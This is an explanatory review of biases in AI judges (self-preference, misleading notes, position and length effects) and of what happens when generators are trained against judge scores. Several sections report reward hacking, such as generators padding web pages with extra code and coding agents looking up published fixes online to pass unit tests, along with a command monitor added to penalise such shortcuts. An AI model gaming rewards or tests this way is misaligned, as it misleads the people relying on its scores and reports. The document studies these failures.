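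Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, and three models were biased against their own answers.

The simple excess is much smaller, at 2.3 points. The published counts imply that people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%), while GPT-4 preferred its own in 2,012 (89.9%). People preferred the other answer so rarely that even a strong tendency by GPT-4 to overturn those votes barely changed its overall rate. The 52 points may also overstate favouritism, because votes against a much stronger model probably include a larger share of close calls and careless choices than votes for it.

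Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity.

Most of the judges the researchers could test chose low-perplexity answers more often than people did. Among answers of similar perplexity, it made little difference for most of these judges whether the judge or another model had written the answer. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, so they couldn't test whether familiarity explains its bias.

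The two explanations are compatible, since a model may recognise its own text partly because the text is predictable. Removing the judge's own outputs from the comparison is enough if the bias comes from authorship, but may not be if it comes from familiarity, because outputs from related models may benefit too.

### Controlling for quality and mistakes

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment from the score a judge gives its own response. This controls for the quality of the response, but the reference judgments come from other language models, which may differ from people in the same way the judge does.

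Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions with checkable answers, including short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP+. They compared 11 judges' answers with those of seven other models. Larger judges picked their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it picked its own.

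The researchers call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B did this in 86% of cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was correct. On MBPP+, large judges did so in roughly 50% to 75% of such cases. These rates cover only problems the judge had already failed to solve, so it might have chosen the same wrong answer just as often if another model had written it.

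Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this directly. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, then compares another model's wrong answer with the same correct one. Self-preference is the difference:

excess = p(judge picks its own wrong answer) − p(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

These are some of the results for code, where unit tests determine which solution is correct:

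| Judge | Picks its own wrong solution | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |

The 11 judges tested on code picked the wrong solution 33% of the time on average, but the average excess was only 4 points. Seven judges still showed a statistically significant excess. The control also changes which judges look worst. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate but no excess, while Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower raw rates and the largest excess.

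Across all their tasks, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' general errors. The remainder can still be large. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. But when the researchers repeated the 2024 news summary test, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. That result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

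This control may remove some real bias along with the errors. A judge that favours predictable text may also favour another model's wrong answer for that reason, and the subtraction removes this effect. The remaining excess is therefore a better measure of bias toward the judge's own output than of bias toward predictable text in general. The code results also do not measure how much more the judge favours its own output than people do, because their labels come from unit tests.

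*MM-JudgeBias* found that judges that read images gave higher scores to their own written responses. This doesn't establish whether a judge favours pictures from an image generator in its own model family. To test that, researchers would need human votes on the same pairs of pictures and, preferably, a second judge from another family.

### Leaving the judge out of the ranking

AutoCodeArena, a benchmark introduced in *BigCodeArena*, ranks models on 600 coding requests without collecting new human votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each model's program, including the results of running it, with one written by GPT-4.1. The researchers leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking so that it can't favour its own programs.

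This precaution removes only the most direct form of self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 are still in the ranking, tied for second behind GPT-5. They may deserve that position, but they could also benefit if the judge favours code that resembles its own. GPT-5's lead shows only that any such bias was too small to put a Claude model first. Repeating the ranking with a judge from another company would help show whether the choice of judge explains the Claude models' position.

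Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds a particular answer highly predictable. They did not test this method, and it requires access to the judge's token probabilities. A panel would also keep any bias that all its members share.

### Misleading notes about code

*Bias in the Loop* tests whether a judge's verdict changes when the code stays the same but its description changes. Its pairs come from CodeJudgeBench, so the labels reflect correctness rather than human preference. The researchers attached notes to both answers, always putting the flattering or distinctive note on the first. For example, one prompt described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as an unrefined draft. They ran each comparison with the correct answer in each position.

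The table combines the two orders for the code-generation pairs. Each cell gives the approximate share of verdicts for the first solution, then the accuracy:

| Note on the first solution | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46%, 71% accurate | 58%, 53% accurate |
| Follows an expert handbook | 50%, 72% | 77%, 51% |
| Refined version | 56%, 71% | 85%, 52% |
| Confident tone | 55%, 72% | 92%, 51% |
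| From the judge's own model family | 47%, 71% | 59%, 55% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 39%, 69% | 29%, 51% |

The notes changed many verdicts but hardly affected average accuracy, because they helped when the first solution was correct and hurt when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing without a note, so it had little else to base its choice on. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and the notes affected it less, but it gave a usable verdict on only about half of these pairs.

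Telling the judge that the first solution came from its own model family made almost no difference. This fits the view that the familiarity of the text matters more than a label, but it conflicts with the label effect Panickssery and colleagues found on one dataset.

The note about detail made both judges less likely to choose the first solution. The code itself didn't get any longer, so this result doesn't show a bias against long code. A judge may mark down a solution described as long and still favour one that actually is long.

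The notes can also make a biased judge look more reliable. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict in two identical runs on 59% of the code-generation pairs. With the note about a confident tone, it did so on 86%, because it nearly always picked the first solution.

Zhao and colleagues also report large effects for a GPT judge, but those accuracy figures are not usable as evidence. In each column, they equal the Qwen3-4B figures plus a constant (12.48 points for code generation overall, for example), except that any value that would exceed 97.5% appears as exactly 97.5%. Independent runs of a different model would not produce this pattern. It is also a reason for caution about the rest of the study.

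### Whether reasoning first reduces bias

In *Bias in the Loop*, misleading notes could still mislead judges that wrote their own solution and an explanation before giving a verdict. The experiment had no version without this reasoning, so it can't show whether the judges would have done worse without it.

Jayarao and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3-4B on a sample of RewardBench pairs. They changed something that should not affect the verdict, then measured consistency with reasoning switched off and on:

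| Change | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| "90% of people" prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| An answer carries an author's name, such as ChatGPT | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| An answer carries a demographic label | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant sentence appears | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| The wrong answer becomes longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning improved every average. It cut the inconsistency from swapping the order of the answers from 16.6% to 8.7%. Length remained the hardest problem, although the length test used only pairs with checkable answers, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

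Much of the improvement from reasoning may come from more stable verdicts in general rather than resistance to a particular bias. When an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter was added, 89.2% of verdicts stayed consistent without reasoning and 93.8% with it. That 4.6-point gain is more than half the gain seen when the answers swapped places. Author names reduced consistency no more than the irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and only slightly more with it.

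The improvement also depended on the task. When the order of the answers was swapped, reasoning raised consistency from 76.4% to 96.4% on mathematics and code but left it at 95.3% on ordinary chat. A judge that has found the error in a proof can rely less on position. With author names on Chat Hard, however, consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

The evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that judges trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary step-by-step prompting and subtracted the rate at which judges picked other models' wrong answers. The benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen judges showed more self-preference with reasoning than without. Both results could hold if reasoning helps a judge make fewer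 mistakes overall but doesn't reliably stop it from favouring its own answers.

A critique can also rationalize a biased verdict. In one example from *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B compared the same two solutions to a problem about palindromic numbers with and without a note saying that the first came with detailed reasoning. Without the note, it questioned whether the first solution would always find the best answer and chose the second as correct but slow. With the note, it called the first solution correct and efficient and treated the second one's slowness as decisive.

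The first solution was correct, so the note led the judge to the right verdict. A single example is weak evidence, because Qwen3-4B changed its verdict on about 16% of code-generation pairs when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. To show that the note caused the new reasons, they would need to run both prompts many times and compare how often each criticism appears.

Telling a judge to guard against bias takes less compute than retraining it, but most judges still favoured the first answer when the MT-Bench prompt told them to ignore order and length. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) examines both warning the judge about a specific bias and having the judge or a trained critic check for bias before the judge evaluates the answers again. Its tests include wrong answers with invented citations or professional formatting. A second critique could identify a bias that the first one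 missed, but if the same model writes both, the second may justify the original mistake.

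## What happens when generators are optimised against these scores

A judge can match human preferences on a benchmark and still be a poor reward, because a fixed test set contains outputs that existed before anyone trained against the judge. During training, the generator produces new outputs, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them.

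### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose 1% of a model's web pages contain hundreds of lines of useless code, and a judge scores each of these pages 3 points too high. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such page, so this mistake can lower the judge's agreement with people by at most 2 percentage points.

Training makes the same mistake matter far more. If it fully maximises the score minus the KL penalty, as in the RLHF formula given earlier, the new probability of an output is

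p_now = p_before × e^(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.5 and the pages are otherwise equally good, the extra 3 points multiply the odds of a padded page by e^6, or about 403. Padded pages go from 1% of the output to 80%. The average score rises by 2.4 points although no page has improved.

A larger β limits this kind of reward hacking but also limits real improvement. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed judge can remain effective, because a stronger generator finds new ways to exploit it. Developers would then have to keep improving the judge along with the generator.

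### How much noise training can tolerate

GRPO compares several outputs for the same request, so the effect of the judge's noise depends on its size relative to the real differences between those outputs. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *WebCoder* while training a 27-billion-parameter model to build web applications. Their reward is zero if the application fails to build or render. Otherwise, 60% of it comes from programmatic checks and 40% from a vision-language judge that grades a screenshot.

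When the judge graded the same screenshot repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the median of three grades cut this to 0.019, and using five grades instead of three reduced it by only another 7%. Because the judge supplies 40% of the reward, this leaves noise of about 0.008 in the reward, compared with a standard deviation of 0.078 between rewards for different applications built for the same request.

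Noise therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance in these rewards. With one grade instead of three, noise would account for about 13%. If a single grade were the whole reward and the real differences stayed the same, nearly half of the variance would be noise.

As with averaged critiques, a median of three or thirty grades wouldn't help against a padded page that fools the judge every time.

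### Longer code for judges that don't use the page

The Qwen team trained a model to build web pages with three judges as rewards. The "visual" and "hybrid" judges used only static evidence (screenshots and source code). The third was the team's interactive judge, which scores a recording of planned actions in a browser. The team plans all the actions at once because choosing them one by one uses more resources and lets early errors affect later steps.

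Under the static judges, the generator learned to raise its scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript. Its code length stayed stable under the interactive judge, and it reached higher test scores. The length result is clearer evidence, because a higher test score could partly reflect the biases of whichever judge gave it.

*The Verification Horizon* attributes the difference to the interactive judge basing its reward on how the page behaves rather than on its source code. But the interactive judge also reads the source, so hiding the code may be unnecessary as long as the judge can check what the code does.

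The team also used the interactive judge to select training examples. A model produced four pages per request, the judge picked the best one, and the model learned to imitate these picks. The model's score in the team's own human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence that people would notice an improvement. However, the team did not report the same experiment with a static judge, so the gain may come from selection in general.

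Running code doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded coding agents for passing unit tests after fixing bugs in real projects. Some agents searched the internet for the published fix instead of finding the bug. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts passed the tests using such shortcuts. During training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of solutions reached without shortcuts fell.

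The team then added a monitor that read each agent's commands and penalised suspicious ones. Another model regularly searched for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. Passes that relied on shortcuts fell to 0.6%, and honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the same kind of monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to count them at the end, so neither figure accounts for tricks it failed to recognise.

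### A reward model that never reads the code

Chi and colleagues tested a more drastic remedy by training Qwen3.5-9B to build web applications, once with a reward model that read only the code and once with one that received only a recording of the application in use. They made the recordings with random clicks to save time, and therefore left out games.

Both reward models were scalar. The one that read code agreed with people slightly more often on the fixed test set, so a developer choosing by agreement alone would have picked it.

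They led to different results when used as rewards. On 600 test requests, the generator trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained on the code reader's scores. Its applications failed to build 11.5% of the time (about 69 failures), compared with 18.7% (about 112). The choice of test requests is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could still be partly due to luck in training, because the researchers trained each version only once.

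Both versions received the same penalties for build failures. An application that didn't build, for example, scored −4.5 whichever reward model was in use. One possible explanation for the failures is that longer code has more places to go wrong.

The generator trained on recordings also beat the original Qwen3.5-9B, with a win-rate gain of 6.7 points. An automated judge picked the winners and considered only applications that built and rendered. The researchers describe the generator's quality as comparable to that of the one trained on the code reader's scores. Its advantage over that generator was therefore shorter code that built more often, rather than applications that looked or worked better once they ran.

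Neither reward used a critique, so the improvement must come from the evidence the reward model was given. A reward model that never receives the code can't directly reward extra lines of it. It may have other weaknesses, such as overrating showy animation, that a longer run would expose. This run lasted only 35 updates, though it also had no KL penalty to limit how far the generator drifted.

### Repairing faults without retraining

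A judge's findings can also improve an output directly. In another experiment, Chi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna a set of games with known faults, such as a player who falls through platforms. Luna tried to repair each game, checked its own work and tried again, up to five times. One version of Luna checked its repairs by reading the code, and the other also played the game. GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model, then judged which repairs had worked.

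Luna fixed 75.5% of the faults when it could play the games and 55.4% when it could only read the code. Sol also played the games to judge whether the faults were fixed, which might favour the version of Luna that played, but that version still led when Sol only read the code. Luna's verdicts were also closer to Sol's when Luna had played the game, so it was less likely to stop while a fault remained.

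Both percentages may be somewhat too high, because Sol's final check probably passed some failed repairs. In a separate test on faults that people had confirmed, Sol recognised 71.1% by playing and 63.0% from code alone.

### RationalRewards as a reward for image generators

For images, Wang and colleagues compared RationalRewards, their 8-billion-parameter judge that writes reasons before its scores, with its teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, and with a scalar reward model. The teacher has no special training as a judge. In each case, the training algorithm generated several images per request and adjusted the generator toward the higher-scoring ones.

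These are the results for generating images from text, on a benchmark called UniGenBench++:

| Generator | Before training | Scalar (MultiReward) | Untrained 32B judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

Training with the scalar reward made two of the three generators worse. All three scored 9 to 12 points lower on style but higher on layout. Qwen-Image showed clear reward hacking, as the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly deteriorated.

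The two judges that write reasons, RationalRewards and the untrained 32B model, agreed with people almost equally often on generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2, but RationalRewards was the better reward for every generator. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 32B model's scores are noisy, so two similar images may receive quite different ones. That would fit these results, because the benchmark has judges compare two images, while generators are trained on scores for single images. Only RationalRewards had practised scoring images singly.

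For editing, the scalar alternative was EditReward. The last column shows a different use of RationalRewards, in which it revises the request instead of training the generator:

| Generator and benchmark | Before | EditReward | Untrained 32B judge | RationalRewards | Revised request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 Kontext, ImgEdit-Bench | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| Flux.1 Kontext, GEdit-Bench | 6.51 | 6.88 | 6.82 | 7.37 | 7.23 |
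| Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit-Bench | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit-Bench | 7.56 | 7.77 | 7.79 | 8.29 | 8.33 |

Here, agreement with people on a fixed test set predicted well how useful each model would be as a reward. EditReward and the 32B judge had matched people about equally often and were about equally useful. RationalRewards had matched people more often and was the most useful.

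All these benchmarks use automatic grading. A generator could improve on them by producing images that vision-language models rate highly, so the results would be stronger with human votes on the same images.

### Does having to justify a score prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues argue that writing a critique first makes a reward model harder to exploit. A scalar reward model can give an image a higher score for a glossy texture without having to explain why. RationalRewards has to discuss several aspects of the image before scoring them, and they think it is hard to write a coherent case for a high score that the image doesn't support. During their training runs, RationalRewards' scores on held-out requests rose along with the benchmark results.

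The text-to-image results are consistent with this argument. Both judges that write reasons improved all three generators, while the scalar reward improved only one. But the models also differ in size, base model and training data. For editing, the much larger 32B judge, which writes reasons, did no better than the scalar EditReward, which had also learned from human preferences. The direct test would be to compare RationalRewards with a version trained to give the same scores without the reasons, but the researchers did not train one.

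Writing about an aspect of the image doesn't guarantee improvement in it, either. RationalRewards assesses the legibility of text, but SD-3.5-Medium's score for text fell from 15.23 to 10.05 when it trained on these rewards. Under the scalar reward it rose to 21.84. (The other two generators did improve at text with RationalRewards.)

The Qwen team's static judges are harder to reconcile with the argument. The team's published prompts for judging code and screenshots require the judge to examine both, "provide detailed reasoning" before scoring each item on a checklist, and choose the lower score when in doubt. If the static judges in the training experiment used these prompts or similar ones, requiring reasons did not stop the generator from inflating its scores with longer code.

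The same prompts suggest how this could happen, because they tell the judge that "dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code". If the checklist asks for a working filter, a generator can add event handlers, transitions and error messages to a filter that does nothing. The judge can truthfully cite each of these as evidence for a high score, but it cannot find out that the filter doesn't work. Requiring the judge to give reasons only helps if it has evidence that could contradict them.

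Chi and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since their scalar reward model gave no reasons and still did not create an incentive to write longer code. Reasons may be more useful for still images, where the judge at least receives the whole output.

### Revising the request instead of the generator

The last column of the editing table comes from a single round of critique and revision, which doesn't change the generator's weights. The generator makes an image, and RationalRewards critiques it. If any aspect scores below 3 out of 4, RationalRewards rewrites the request to address the fault, and the generator makes a new image.

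Revision scored higher than reinforcement learning in three of the four rows, and for both generators on PICABench, a test of physically realistic edits (48.1 against 44.3, and 55.7 against 54.1). Much of Flux.1 Kontext's gain from revision came from removing objects, where its score rose from 2.94 to 3.84, and extracting them, where it rose from 2.15 to 3.37. Reinforcement learning did not improve removal and improved extraction less.

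Wang and colleagues hypothesise that generators can often do more than a plain request brings out. One reason for caution is that their tables present revision as an alternative to reinforcement learning, but in the text they attribute some of the same scores to revision combined with reinforcement learning. If the text is right, those scores show that the two methods work well together, not that revision can replace training.

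The loop also gives the generator a second attempt whenever the first one scores badly, and part of the gain could come from that alone. On PICABench, revision scored 2.8 and 4.7 points higher than a method that rewrites requests before any image is generated, so basing the revision on the failed image probably helps. A fairer control would generate a second image from the original request.

Critiquing an image with RationalRewards adds about 0.4 seconds, not counting the time to generate the second image. Reinforcement learning took about 384 GPU-hours for one generator. If the critique occupies one GPU for those 0.4 seconds, revision would use less computing than training for the first 3.5 million or so images, and more after that.

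### The cost of a critique for every sample

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every output the generator produces. Chi and colleagues' short run produced 3,072 applications per update and about 107,500 in total. At the speeds Jiao and colleagues measured for text judges, that many judgments would take 27 minutes with a scalar model and 152 hours with a reasoning judge. Averaging eight critiques per application would raise the reasoning judge's time to more than 1,200 hours.

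Developers can spread this work over many GPUs, and short critiques take less time (0.4 seconds for RationalRewards). But the generator can't learn from an output until its score arrives, so a slow judge can leave expensive hardware idle.

### Learning from critiques without writing them

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit of critiques without this drawback. They train JRM, a reward model for edited images, both to write an analysis and to give a score, but in use it gives only the score.

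JRM starts from Qwen3-VL-8B. It reads the original image, the edited image and the request, and condenses them into one internal state. A small reward head turns this state into two scores, one for following the request and one for visual quality. The training examples also contain a written analysis. Another model wrote it after being told the score the edit had received, and had to point to the edited regions and justify that score. JRM trains on

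loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × language loss

The ranking loss is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that treats each score as uncertain, so inconsistent labels affect it less. The language loss is ordinary next-word prediction on the analysis. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.7, which puts most of the weight on the language loss.

Both losses adjust the same model. To write that a dog's left ear is blurred, the model has to represent the blur, and the reward head can then use that information too. After training, developers turn off text generation, and JRM scores an edit in a single pass, as a scalar model does. Yang and colleagues give no timings, but state that each score takes the same amount of computation as it would with a scalar model of this design.

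JRM judged 85.1% of comparisons correctly in EditReward-Bench, compared with 79.2% for EditReward and 75.5% for GPT-5. On edits in Multimodal RewardBench 2, JRM scored 69.3%, compared with 65.7% for EditReward and 61.9% for GPT-5. JRM leads GPT-5 only when judges score one image at a time. When GPT-5 saw both edits together in Hu and colleagues' tests, it reached 73.8%. EditReward has an older base model than JRM.

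The best evidence for the written analysis is a version of JRM trained with α set to 0, which removes the language loss and leaves everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues used both versions, along with EditReward, to train the image editor OmniGen2:

| Reward | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.42 | 3.44 |
| EditReward | 7.19 | 3.63 |
| JRM without written analysis | 7.24 | 3.67 |
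| JRM | 7.42 | 3.94 |

Learning from the analysis raised the gain on ImgEdit-Bench from 0.23 to 0.50 points and the gain on GEdit-Bench from 0.82 to 1.00. The scalar reward accounted for most of the GEdit-Bench gain. Agreement with people also rose with α on both preference benchmarks, although the researchers used those benchmarks to choose which checkpoints to report.

Yang and colleagues say that JRM has internalised the reasoning. As evidence, they show that its internal states vary along about 92 effective dimensions, compared with 47 for the version without analysis. This shows that JRM retains more varied information about an image, but not that it reasons. Training it to write plain descriptions of the images might have a similar effect.

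JRM can still write an analysis if developers turn that feature back on. The researchers used the analysis to guide second attempts at poor edits, much like the loop in RationalRewards. The average score rose by 2.39 points among the 91 edits that an automatic grader had scored below 3 out of 10, but by only 0.44 among the 254 edits scored below 7. Some of this improvement would happen without any critique, because an unusually bad edit is likely to be followed by a better one. The experiment had no second attempts without the analysis, so it can't show how much the analysis contributed.
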